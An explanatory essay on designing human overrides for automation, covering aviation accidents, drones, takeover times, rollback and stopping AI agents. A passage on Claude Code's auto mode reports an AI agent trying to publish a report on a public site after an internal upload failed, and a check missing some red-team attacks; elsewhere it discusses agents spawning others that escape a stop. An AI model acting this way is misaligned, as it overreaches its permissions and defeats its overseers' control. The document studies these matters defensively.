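Experienced pilots already choose simpler automation when they are short of time. Shortly after takeoff in the Los Angeles simulation, 93% of them used a simple mode on the autopilot panel to join a radio course. Most newcomers chose the fully programmed mode, which meant looking down to type. At 29,000 feet, with more time, most experienced pilots chose the programmed mode.

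### Showing what the automation will do next

Most cockpits show the current mode but don't show clearly what will follow. Dekker complained in 2012 that most automated cockpits still had no obvious display of the planned climb or descent. Pilots had to work it out from symbols on a map, including moving green arcs.

A side-view display of the planned path would have helped the captain in Palmer's case. When he changed the climb rate, the line showing the path would have continued up through 5,000 feet instead of levelling off there. He would still have had to look at the display, so designers need to test it with busy crews.

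Pilots can hear an announcement wherever they are looking. It should state what has changed, since people are slow to notice that a symbol has vanished. "No altitude limit" is much clearer than a blank window. But the automation can change modes many times during a busy approach, and pilots would soon stop listening if every change made a sound. It makes sense to save the sound for changes that remove a protection, such as when the autothrottle stops controlling speed.

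### Training for rare transitions

Sarter and Woods found that training taught "recipes" for standard tasks, which work until something unusual happens. In the simulator study, three of the 20 pilots could describe how the autothrottle behaves during takeoff but didn't use that knowledge when they had to abort one. Practising rare transitions in a simulator should help pilots use what they know when they need it.

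Mauro and colleagues recommend that pilots learn four things about each mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what targets it pursues, and what it does when it reaches or misses them. On the first point, the hold mode at San Francisco did not control speed.

Training has limits. One training manager told Woods and Sarter, "They're building a system that takes more time than we have for training people." A US aviation safety group quoted by De Boer and Dekker found that training had failed to eliminate errors with flight management systems. An exception that matters once in a career is easy to forget, so if low-speed protection works in every mode but one, it is safer to make it work in that mode too.

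## Building an override that works in the time available

Some surprises will get past good design and training, so the operator also needs an override, and it has to take effect before the harm does. The word covers five different acts, each of which asks something different of the machine:

| Act | Example | What the machine must do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disregard | A buyer ignores the purchasing agent's choice of supplier | Drop the proposal | The software goes ahead anyway when a veto period runs out |
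| Redirect | The operator sends a drone to a different pier | Abandon the old goal, make a new plan and show it | The drone finishes the old leg first, or the new order breaks a limit |
| Reverse | The buyer cancels an order the agent placed | Restore the earlier state and list anything it can't restore | The supplier has already shipped, or the agent places the order again |
| Take over | The operator flies a drone by hand | Hold steady until the operator has control, then let go completely | Both steer at once, or neither does |
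| Stop | The operator halts all three drones | Cease the action and enter a safe state | No safe state exists, or only part of the system stops |

The acts also differ in how much the operator has to know. To redirect a drone, the operator needs a better plan than its current one. To take over, they need to know its position, speed and surroundings. To press "stop", they only need to know that something is wrong, so stopping is often the best first step when time is short, provided the machine has a safe state to go to.

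### Counting the seconds

An override works in time if this margin is positive:

margin = time until harm − (alert + notice + understand + decide + transmit + take effect)

Suppose a drone is flying at 20 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area. Its software starts to alert the operator when the edge is 300 metres, or 15 seconds, away.

| Step | Time | Distance left afterwards |
|---|---|---|
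| The alert reaches the operator's screen | 1 second | 280 metres |
| The operator notices it | 3 seconds | 220 metres |
| The operator understands which drone is in trouble and why | 5 seconds | 120 metres |
| The operator decides what to do | 2 seconds | 80 metres |
| The order reaches the drone | 0.5 seconds | 70 metres |
| The drone turns away | 3 seconds | 10 metres |

The operator succeeds with half a second to spare. If they took eight seconds instead of five to understand the alert, the drone would fly 50 metres past the edge.

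An alert at 500 metres would give the operator 25 seconds, leaving a margin of 10.5 seconds. The drone could also halve its speed as soon as it sent the alert at 300 metres, which would give the operator nearly 30 seconds. But if alerts come too early, operators learn to ignore them, because many drones 500 metres from the edge would have turned in time anyway.

At full speed, the drone travels 290 metres during the six steps. If it can't give that much warning, perhaps because the site is only 250 metres across, onboard software has to enforce the boundary. The same applies if the data link might fail, or if crossing the edge would be too dangerous to leave to one person's reaction time. The drone needs three seconds to turn and perhaps one to detect the edge, so the software has to start responding at least 80 metres before the edge.

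The two methods work well together. If the drone alerts the operator at 500 metres and turns by itself at 80, the operator has 21 seconds to get an order to it and needs only 11.5. Whether the operator may switch off the automatic turn is a separate decision.

### How quickly people take over

Driving researchers have measured the human part of this sequence in well over a hundred experiments on cars that steer and brake by themselves until they meet something they can't handle. They usually measure takeover time from the car's request, or the appearance of the hazard, to the driver's first steering or braking.

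Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were a second faster the second time they took over, so experiments that repeat the event will underestimate how long a driver needs the first time. In a smaller set of studies, a sound or vibration cut takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual request.

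Drivers also took 1.35 seconds longer when they had more time available. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave them a 60-second countdown. Takeover times therefore depend partly on how urgent people think the situation is, and the 2.72-second average isn't a limit on human ability.

The average is even less suitable as a design target. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, warned that averages hide the slowest drivers, and that collisions come from those drivers. Conditions that raised the average also tended to widen the spread.

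In one experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84. If their times followed a log-normal curve, a lopsided shape that often fits reaction times, roughly 8% of them would need more than seven seconds, a common allowance in these experiments, and about 1% would need more than ten.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found recommended allowances of 5 to 15 seconds for drivers to take control. In the studies that reported enough detail, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds, and the recommended allowance was six seconds longer on average. Takeover time ends when drivers first deliberately turn the wheel or press the brake, so they need the extra time to steer around whatever is in front of them.

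No fixed time allowance suits every driver, so Liang and colleagues propose that the car use cameras and other sensors to predict how long its driver will need, then add a buffer. They acknowledge this needs more research. The buffer matters most for unusual drivers or situations, because the prediction is likely to be least accurate for them.

The times may also differ on real roads. Four manufacturers reported 1,143 takeovers that took only 1.14 seconds on average, though the drivers were probably test drivers who expected trouble. A drone operator will usually need longer because they have to work out which drone is in trouble, whereas a driver is already in the affected vehicle and can often see the hazard through the windscreen.

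### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had several overrides, but two crews couldn't use them well enough to save their aircraft. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which tended to push the nose up further when it was already high, so it added software called MCAS to bring the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original version relied on a single sensor to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

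Pilots adjust the stabiliser, or "trim" the aircraft, so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737* (2022) explains how each control affected MCAS:

| Control | Effect | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling back on the column | Normally interrupts automatic nose-down trim | Boeing had disabled this interruption while MCAS was active |
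| Thumb switches on the control wheel | Stop the movement and reverse it | MCAS could act again after five seconds |
| Cutout switches between the pilots | Cut power to the trim motor | The thumb switches stop working too |
| Trim wheel | Moves the stabiliser by cable, without power | It takes about 15 turns per degree, and can be hard to turn |

The longer a pilot waited to cut the power, the more turns of the wheel it took to reverse the movement by hand. One MCAS activation could move the stabiliser up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds, or roughly a quarter of a degree per second. A pilot who cut the power after three seconds would need about 11 turns, while one who waited ten seconds would need about 38.

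On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with a sensor reading about 20 degrees too high. The captain's control column began shaking continuously, which warns that an aircraft is about to stall. Alerts also showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Indonesia's accident investigators, KNKT, found that these warnings obscured the real problem and that the noise may have kept the crew from hearing the trim wheel spin.

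MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes. The captain corrected it with his thumb switches each time, but never mentioned this to the first officer. Barshi, Degani and colleagues suggest in *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* that he may not have been fully conscious of doing it. He then handed the controls to the first officer, who didn't trim enough. The force needed on the column rose above 100 pounds, though US rules allow at most 75. All 189 people on board died.

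A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), a third pilot in the cockpit seems to have been crucial in helping them solve the problem. The captain used the cutout switches, and the crew flew to their destination using the hand-turned wheel. After landing, he reported the warnings on his display, but not the nose-down movements or his use of the switches.

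The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used the cutout switches, on 10 March 2019, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim. Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* reports the investigators' conclusion that nobody could move the trim wheel above 220 knots with the stabiliser 2.5 degrees or more out of position. The crew restored power to use the thumb switches. They made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

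### Why the overrides had looked sufficient

Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds. It also assumed that they could control each MCAS activation with the column alone, so the cutout switches would be available but not essential. KNKT rejected that reasoning because the crew on the earlier flight had needed the switches.

Boeing had tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) points out that these tests did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the control column did not shake and no disagreement messages appeared. The pilots in the simulator therefore had one clear problem to diagnose, whereas the accident crews had several alerts at once and no obvious sign of which to deal with first. Boeing had thus measured how long pilots took to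 understand the problem under easier conditions than the accident crews faced.

The controls were also inconsistent. If the autopilot drove the nose down by mistake, pulling back on the column stopped the trim motor, but if MCAS did it, the motor kept running. Barshi and colleagues note that a pilot who didn't know which system was at fault couldn't predict whether pulling back would help. The Lion Air crew didn't know that MCAS existed.

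Investigators disagree about how much the second crew contributed to the crash. The Ethiopian report blamed only Boeing and called the final dive "unrecoverable", but US and French authorities sharply criticised the report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Whatever the crew's role, an override is badly designed if people can find the right switch but still can't undo the damage.

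Boeing revised the MCAS software so that it acts only if both sensors agree and activates only once in response to a false reading. Pilots can also always overcome MCAS with the column. This last change is particularly good because pulling back was the first thing the Lion Air crews did, and an override works fastest when it is the action people would take anyway.

### When stopping is dangerous

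Cutting power to the trim motor stopped MCAS but left the stabiliser in a dangerous position. Many machines have the same problem, because the effects of what they were doing continue after they stop. An aircraft has to keep flying, and a car that halts in a fast lane may be hit from behind.

Such machines need a fallback manoeuvre that takes them to a safe state. A driverless car might pull onto the hard shoulder or, if it can't reach one, slow down gradually with its hazard lights on. The fallback must not rely on the part that has failed. If the car's cameras have failed, it needs another sensor or a recent map of the road around it to find the shoulder.

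A safe state may also be temporary. If a drone has 40% of its battery left, needs 28% to get home with its reserve intact, and uses 4% a minute while hovering, it can hover for three minutes. After that, the stop command has to send it home. The operator's screen should show how much time is left, because an operator who thinks the danger is over may turn to something else.

A machine can begin a fallback while it waits for a person to respond. Liang and colleagues describe cars that start to slow down when they ask the driver to take over. Slowing down gives the driver more time, and if the driver doesn't respond, the car is already slowing to a stop.

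### Undoing work on a computer

Stopping software halfway can leave data in a worse state than finishing or never starting. Suppose the purchasing firm's agent is converting 10,000 supplier records to a new format, and the buyer stops it after 6,000. If the payment program can read only one of the two formats, it will fail on at least 4,000 records.

Databases can prevent this by treating a set of changes as one transaction. The changes stay provisional until all of them are ready, then take effect together. If someone stops the job early, the database discards them. But a long transaction can hold up everyone else who needs those records, so engineers often split a large job into batches and save a checkpoint, a known good state, after each one.

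If the agent converts 20 records a second in batches of 500, each batch takes 25 seconds. A buyer who presses "stop" can have the software either finish the current batch, which takes at most another 25 seconds, or discard it, which loses at most 25 seconds of work. The firm still has to make sure its payment program can read both formats until the job is complete.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint is called rollback. It can erase good work, such as a colleague's correction to a phone number after the checkpoint. It also can't undo anything outside the database. If the agent has paid a supplier and the firm then rolls back its records, the invoice will appear unpaid and the agent may pay it again. The firm should therefore keep a separate log of payments and messages that rollback doesn't affect, and have the software check it before repeating a payment or message.

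How an agent acts affects how easily people can stop it. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that click through ordinary screens with agents that issue commands directly to the computer. Commands are often easier to log, but one command can do much more damage than one click. An operator has many chances to stop an agent that deletes 214 invoices one at a time, but no chance to stop a single command that deletes them all. For large deletions, a good compromise is for the command to move the files to a holding area for 30 days.

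Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, doubt that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks will work well for AI agents. They argue that a shutdown trigger must be specified in advance, which is hard when an agent faces new situations, and that some actions may be impossible to roll back. For these reasons, they think Article 14 of the EU's AI Act naively assumes that people can halt an agent or reverse its actions.

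The point about triggers applies mainly to automatic shutdowns. A person can press "stop" for a reason that nobody wrote down. But they have to notice the problem first, and an agent can do a lot in the 10 seconds that the drone's operator needed to notice an alert and choose a response. The objection to rollback is stronger, and it supports asking for consent before irreversible steps, because an override can't undo them.

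### Stopping an agent that has started others

An AI agent can divide a job among other agents, which can start more of their own. If the purchasing agent starts five agents to collect quotes and each of those starts four, 26 agents are running. Closing the first one may leave the other 25 running, with nobody waiting for their results.

The order of the steps matters. If the firm closed the agents one by one, those still running could start replacements. It would be better to proceed like this:

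1. Block any new agents from starting.
2. Withdraw the agents' access to payments, email and anything else they could do harm with.
3. Order every agent to finish or undo its current step and then stop.
4. Force any agent still running after a set time to close.
5. Look for leftovers, such as scheduled tasks and orders that suppliers have already received.

Step 2 can itself leave a job half done, so the software that carries out payments should complete or cancel any in progress.

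All this requires a complete list of the agents. The software that starts them should keep the list, because an agent's own account of what it has started may be wrong or out of date. Developers also have to test whether an AI agent complies with a stop order.

Some agents may be running on a computer that the stop order can't reach. Engineers can therefore give each agent permissions that expire after, say, 60 seconds unless a central service renews them. An agent that loses contact can then act for at most another minute. But if the central service breaks down, all 26 agents lose their permissions at about the same time, so each needs a safe way to pause.

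The firm can't use any of these methods on an agent that belongs to a supplier. It can only cancel what it asked for, so its orders should state how to cancel and the deadline for cancelling.

### What a usable override needs

An override should be independent of whatever it stops. If the buyer can stop the purchasing agent only by typing "stop" in a chat window, the stop works only if the model reads the message and acts on it. A button that makes separate software withdraw the agent's access will work even if the model is stuck. The MAX's cutout switches were independent of MCAS, but they also disabled the pilots' powered trim. A switch that disconnected only the automatic commands would have let the Ethiopian crew use their thumb switches without bringing MCAS back.

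The operator also has to be able to reach and work the control in the conditions where they will need it. The crew could reach the trim wheel but couldn't turn it at high airspeed. For an AI agent, this might mean a stop button on the buyer's phone as well as the office computer, and a second person who can press it when the buyer is asleep.

An override should have the same effect in every mode, and its label should make that effect clear. "Stop all drones and hover" is better than "Abort", which could also mean that the drones will fly home or land where they are. If a system needs two kinds of stop, such as finishing the current batch or discarding it, the faster and safer one should be the default.

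The machine should show the operator whether an override order has been sent, whether the machine has received it, and whether it has worked. The valve light that misled the crew at Three Mile Island showed only that the order had been received. The best confirmation is a measured change of direction for the drone at the boundary, and a count of those still running that falls to zero for a group of agents. The system should also record every override automatically and show it to the next operator, who would otherwise depend on a colleague's report, as the crew of Flight 610 did.

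Finally, operators shouldn't be penalised for using the override. Suppose a needless stop costs a factory £500 and failing to stop a real fault costs £50,000. Stopping is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real fault is above 1%. An operator who stops the line each time the chance is 2% will be wrong 49 times out of 50 and still save the factory money. If managers dock their bonus for every needless stop, the operator will wait until they are sure, which may use up all the time available. Managers should use needless stops to improve the alerts, and judge each decision by what the operator knew when they made it.

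## When the machine should be able to refuse or overrule the operator

Designers disagree about whether a machine should ever be able to overrule the person in charge. It makes sense to give the operator the final decision, because the operator answers for the result and may know something that the engineers never considered. But an operator can also be unconscious, disoriented or acting on a mistaken order, and a machine that always defers to the operator will then continue even if harm follows.

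### Hard and soft limits

The two largest makers of airliners have designed their aircraft around different answers to this question. On a modern Airbus, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers enforce hard limits. However far the pilot moves the stick, they won't bank the aircraft past 67 degrees, put more than 2.5 times the force of gravity (2.5 g) on it, or raise the nose so far that the wings stall.

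Boeing's 777 has soft limits. If the pilot banks past about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back, but the pilot can bank further by pushing harder.

The case for hard limits is strongest in a sudden emergency. An Airbus pilot who sees a mountain ahead can pull the stick all the way back and get close to the steepest climb the wings allow, without worrying about a stall. With a soft limit, the pilot has to judge by feel how far to pull, and may pull too little or too much.

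The case for soft limits is that engineers set limits years in advance and can't foresee every emergency. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in one engine, rolled over and fell about 30,000 feet. The aircraft went through about 5 g, twice the 2.5 g its designers had allowed for, before the crew levelled off below 10,000 feet. They landed with a badly damaged tail. If a computer had held the aircraft to 2.5 g, it would have needed more height to pull out. But a hard limit on bank angle might have kept it from rolling over.

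Hard limits also depend on working sensors. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, and its computers turned off the stall protection because the readings were no longer reliable. The crew then stalled the aircraft, which fell for more than three minutes into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

A soft limit makes sense if the operator might have a good reason to cross it. The 3-metre limit in INSPECT BRIDGE is hard, which is reasonable for taking photographs. If the county wrote a play for helping stranded drivers, it might let the operator hold down a button to bring a drone closer. A hard limit is easier to defend when the person most likely to cross it is confused or incapacitated.

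### Pulling up at the last moment

Fighter pilots regularly fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The pilot may be disoriented in cloud, fixated on a target, or unconscious after a hard turn drains blood from the brain. Unconsciousness lasts 12 seconds on average and recovery takes another 15, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

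The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes over in these cases. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot doesn't respond to a prompt, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control.

Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes an F-16 student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor kept radioing him to recover while the jet fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet. The student was less than four seconds from hitting the ground when the jet's automatic recovery system pulled it up. Pilots take an average of 27 seconds to pass out and recover, so no alert could have saved him.

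Shapiro lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because fighter pilots fly low and dive at targets on purpose. A system that pulled up whenever the ground looked close would spoil attacks and could send the aircraft into another in the formation. Waiting until the last moment also makes the decision easier, because a pilot who meant to pull up would already have done it.

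The pilot can still cancel the recovery. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* mentions a pilot override, which on the F-16 is a paddle switch on the control stick. A pilot who knows that the terrain map is wrong can press it. Auto GCAS therefore overrules a pilot who makes a mistake or does nothing, such as one who is unconscious, but not a pilot who deliberately cancels the recovery.

In 2022, the US Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, the latest official count with a date. Lockheed Martin reports 13 pilots saved in 12 F-16s, presumably the same aircraft. The F-22 has one seat, so the total is probably 15 aircraft and 16 pilots.

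The F-22 cases are disputed. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that Lockheed Martin accepted only one of the three. Of the other two, one happened in 2016, when the system sounded an alert and the pilot recovered without further help, so the machine didn't overrule the pilot. The other happened in 2021, when a pilot looking for another aircraft was 4,520 feet above the Pacific, pointing 42 degrees down at about 800 miles an hour. On a straight path, he had about six seconds before impact. The system took over and the jet got no lower than 1,730 feet. The cases are disputed partly because the F-22's version of the system pulls up at a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets, which makes it harder to tell whether the pilot would have crashed.

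Tests completed in 2010 included 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the rule of three, that supports a failure rate below about 1 in 560. The tests are weaker evidence about false activations, which happen in ordinary flying when no recovery is needed. Briggs (2026), in *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet*, reports that the Navy devoted 16 of the 64 test flights of a similar system for older F/A-18s to checking that it wouldn't give false warnings or take over needlessly.

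Insisting on human control also carries risks. Auto GCAS worked in the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, an Air Force pilot and physician, found that the analysis had left out how many hours each type of aircraft had flown. After including them, he concluded that most deaths in fighters happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated. The Air Force began using the system in 2014. In budget documents quoted in Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025), the Navy acknowledges that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades.

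### Two orders over Überlingen

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. If two aircraft are about to collide, their systems coordinate so that one crew gets an order to climb and the other an order to descend. Pilots call this order a resolution advisory. TCAS doesn't move the controls, so the crew has to choose whether to obey the order, including when an air traffic controller has told them to do something else.

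On 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Their collision avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the 757's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the 757's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The collision killed all 71 people on board, as BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) records.

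Early and later accounts differ on which order came first. AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008) reports that the controller spoke just after the first advisory. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, which covers the investigators' final report, says the Tupolev was already descending when TCAS told it to climb. The second sequence makes the crew's choice easier to understand, because obeying TCAS would have meant reversing a descent they had already begun.

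The aircraft could have stayed apart if both crews had followed TCAS, with one climbing and the other descending, or if both had followed the controller, with the 757 staying level while the Tupolev passed below. The controller didn't know what TCAS advice either crew had received, whereas the two aircraft's TCAS units had coordinated theirs, which is a good reason to give TCAS priority in the last seconds.

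The rules were not clear enough at the time. DW quotes an International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) document instructing pilots to follow the advisory, but Russian officials said their pilots should consider both orders and decide for themselves. Albright, an American pilot, thinks it was unfair to blame the Russian crew, because US regulations were clear but ICAO's did not address the issue. He notes that two airliners carrying 677 people had nearly collided in Japan 17 months earlier, in almost identical circumstances.

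ICAO's procedures, revised in 2003, now require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, gives collision with terrain as an example of such danger. Its *ACAS Bulletin 1* (2002), which was in preparation when the aircraft collided, had already urged all crews to follow advisories.

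### A false reading on Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air-data units began sending false readings. Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine* describes false warnings that the aircraft was flying both too slowly and too fast. Two minutes after the fault began, the flight computers reacted to false spikes in the measured angle between the wings and the oncoming air and pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick and later reported that nothing seemed to happen at first.

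The command lasted less than two seconds, according to FlightGlobal, but it threw almost everyone who wasn't wearing a seatbelt to the ceiling. A second, milder dive followed nearly three minutes later. The crew recovered from each dive within seconds and landed at Learmonth in Western Australia. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, according to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the official Australian report.

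The computers had a method for filtering out false readings, but it failed when one unit sent several spikes 1.2 seconds apart. Investigators quoted in flyingpenguin's *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72* knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Airbus later redesigned the method.

### Conditions for machine priority

The case for letting a machine overrule a person is strongest under five conditions. The hazard is narrow and measurable, a person has too little time to deal with it, false activations are rare, the intervention is brief, and control returns at once. The three cases meet them to different degrees:

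| Condition | Auto GCAS | TCAS | Qantas 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, measurable hazard | Yes, a predicted path into mapped ground | Yes, two aircraft converging | A stall is, but the measurement was false |
| Too little time for a person | Yes, often a few seconds | Yes, for a controller to sort out a conflict | Doubtful at 37,000 feet |
| Few false activations | Yes, as far as tests show | Some needless advisories, but most require only a small change of height | Yes, one known case in 28 million hours |
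| Brief intervention | Yes, one roll and pull-up | Yes, usually under a minute | Yes, under two seconds |
| Control returned at once | Yes | The crew never lose it | Within seconds, but after the injuries |

This list should also require that a false activation do no serious harm. The protection involved in Qantas 72 almost never activated falsely, acted for less than two seconds and soon gave control back, yet it injured more than a hundred people. "Do no harm" comes first in Auto GCAS for this reason. The MCAS software on the 737 MAX was much worse when it activated falsely, because it relied on one sensor and kept pushing the nose down after pilots had corrected it.

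A designer applying the condition about time has to consider how often people would use the time well, as well as how much of it they have. An aircraft at 37,000 feet has height to recover from a stall, so its computers could wait a little longer to confirm a suspicious reading than they could near the ground. But the Air France crew had more than three minutes and did not recover.

The A330 may still be safer with stall protection, despite the Qantas accident. If the protection prevented even one fatal crash in those 28 million hours, it probably saved far more people than it hurt. But nobody can count the stalls it prevented, whereas Auto GCAS leaves a record each time it takes over.

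### Blocks that an AI agent's user can't talk past

An AI agent can also refuse an instruction. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks actions in place of the user and can block them. Anthropic's configuration guide divides these blocks into soft and hard denials.

The user can override a soft denial by asking for the exact action, such as overwriting the project's shared history, but asking for a "clean-up" is not enough. A hard denial stays in place whatever the user types. The built-in hard denial covers data exfiltration, which means sending code, passwords or other private data outside the user's trusted systems. To go ahead anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

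Anthropic reports that, in one case inside the company, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed. Auto mode blocked this and asked the user what to do. A user in a hurry might have typed "yes, just share it" without noticing that the site was public. Leaving auto mode is much like using the fighter pilot's paddle switch, because it takes a deliberate act that the agent can't perform for the user.

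Refusing is also a milder power than overruling. Auto GCAS flies the aircraft, but the block only withholds the agent's help and leaves the user free to act. The block can therefore be justified without an emergency, as long as a delay does little harm. However, a company under attack may urgently need to send its logs to an outside security firm, so its staff should know beforehand how to do this themselves.

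The block's trigger is harder to measure than altitude, because what counts as "outside" depends on how the company has configured the software. By default, auto mode trusts only the project's folder and the online copies linked to it, so it can block an upload to the company's own storage. It can also miss real leaks. After improvements, the check missed 7% of synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, down from 12%. These attacks were designed to beat the check, so the figure doesn't measure how often it fails in ordinary use.

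A few actions need a person's approval even when the user has turned off almost all checks. If the agent tries to delete the user's entire home folder in this "bypass" mode, the terminal normally shows a prompt and counts down two minutes. If nobody answers, the software refuses the deletion, according to Anthropic's guide to the modes. Refusing makes sense here because waiting does little harm and the deletion may be permanent. However, the check can miss some deletion commands, and users can also turn the prompt off.

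### Who sets the limit, and who answers for it

The person or machine that a limit restrains shouldn't be able to loosen it on the spot. Claude Code ignores auto-mode rules stored in a project's own files, because a downloaded project could otherwise include permission for its own harmful commands. A developer can add rules but can't remove those the employer has set centrally. A user can't override the built-in exfiltration rule in conversation, but can discard it in the settings by replacing the list it belongs to. An employer that wants a firmer limit can centrally prohibit specific commands, which blocks them in every mode.

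Some limits have to come from an authority wider than a single airline. An airline can choose its own rules for using the autopilot, but it can't sensibly choose whether its pilots follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflict, because the crew of the other aircraft has to follow the same rule. Pilots can't work out that rule themselves in the last half-minute before a possible collision. In a report quoted by FlightGlobal, the German investigators of the Überlingen collision called clear instructions for crews "an essential prerequisite" of TCAS.

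Whoever has the power to change the outcome should be responsible for it. The Qantas crew couldn't alter the protection that pushed the nose down, so the manufacturer was responsible for fixing the fault. A pilot who cancels an Auto GCAS recovery without a good reason is responsible for that choice, provided the pilot was conscious and the warning was clear.

The first time someone enables bypass mode, Claude Code asks them to accept responsibility for what happens without permission checks, and closes if they decline. This is fair when they risk only their own files. It is harder to justify when the agent can damage the data of people who never accepted the risk, or when an employer sets deadlines that staff can meet only by turning the checks off.

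The owner of the purchasing firm could have the software block payments to any supplier whose bank details had changed in the past two days. The buyer couldn't lift the block, but the owner could after phoning the supplier. If the block delayed a genuine payment and the firm lost a delivery, the owner would be responsible for the loss. The owner would also have to decide whether two days was too long, and could judge that only if the software recorded every payment it stopped.

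## How many systems one person can command

The F-22 pilot commanded one drone and the county's operator has three, while Waymo's remote staff respond to queries from thousands of cars. The number of machines one person can handle depends on how often each needs help and how long the help takes, so there's no general limit.

### Neglect time and interaction time

Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get it working acceptably again, including the time to understand the problem. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give the example of a robot that drives in one direction until it meets a tree or a rock, then waits for a new direction. The same robot has a shorter neglect time where obstacles are denser, so each neglect time applies to a robot doing a particular task.

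Suppose a machine runs for 90 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of help. While it runs, the operator can help three others for 30 seconds each, and gets back to the first just as it needs attention again. That makes four machines. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, use the title's term for the number of robots one person can operate:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Longer neglect times don't always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, but it may get less done. Review time can also grow along with neglect time. If an AI agent writes software for 10 minutes and a developer takes 5 minutes to review the result, the fan-out is three. If a newer agent works for an hour but its result takes half an hour to review, the fan-out is still three.

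### Why the formula gives a ceiling

An operator can keep up with four of these machines only by being busy every second, and only if the machines need help one at a time in perfect rotation. If two need help at once, one has to wait. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which performance got significantly worse once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. Three machines would already keep this operator busy 75% of the time.

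A machine can wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell add both kinds of waiting to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

The fan-out in the example falls from four to three if each machine waits an average of 15 seconds, and to two if each waits a minute.

To measure these waits, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Unnoticed problems caused the most waiting, an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds in the queue. Including the waits cut the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped. The cut was 36% with software that armed and fired the weapons itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds.

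Another version of the software warned of busy periods and suggested schedule changes. Its users got so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they neglected the drones. Only three people used each version, so the experiment is weak evidence about which design is best. But the experiment does show that a formula based only on the machines' requests can leave out most of the delay.

Operators may also misjudge how long a machine can run alone. If they check it every 45 seconds when it could run for 90, the fan-out in the example falls to 2.5. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the machine's real ability from the operator's estimate and finds that the two most common fan-out models overestimate how many robots people can handle. People fall further below the ceiling as the gap between ability and estimate widens.

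### A hundred robots at Fort Campbell

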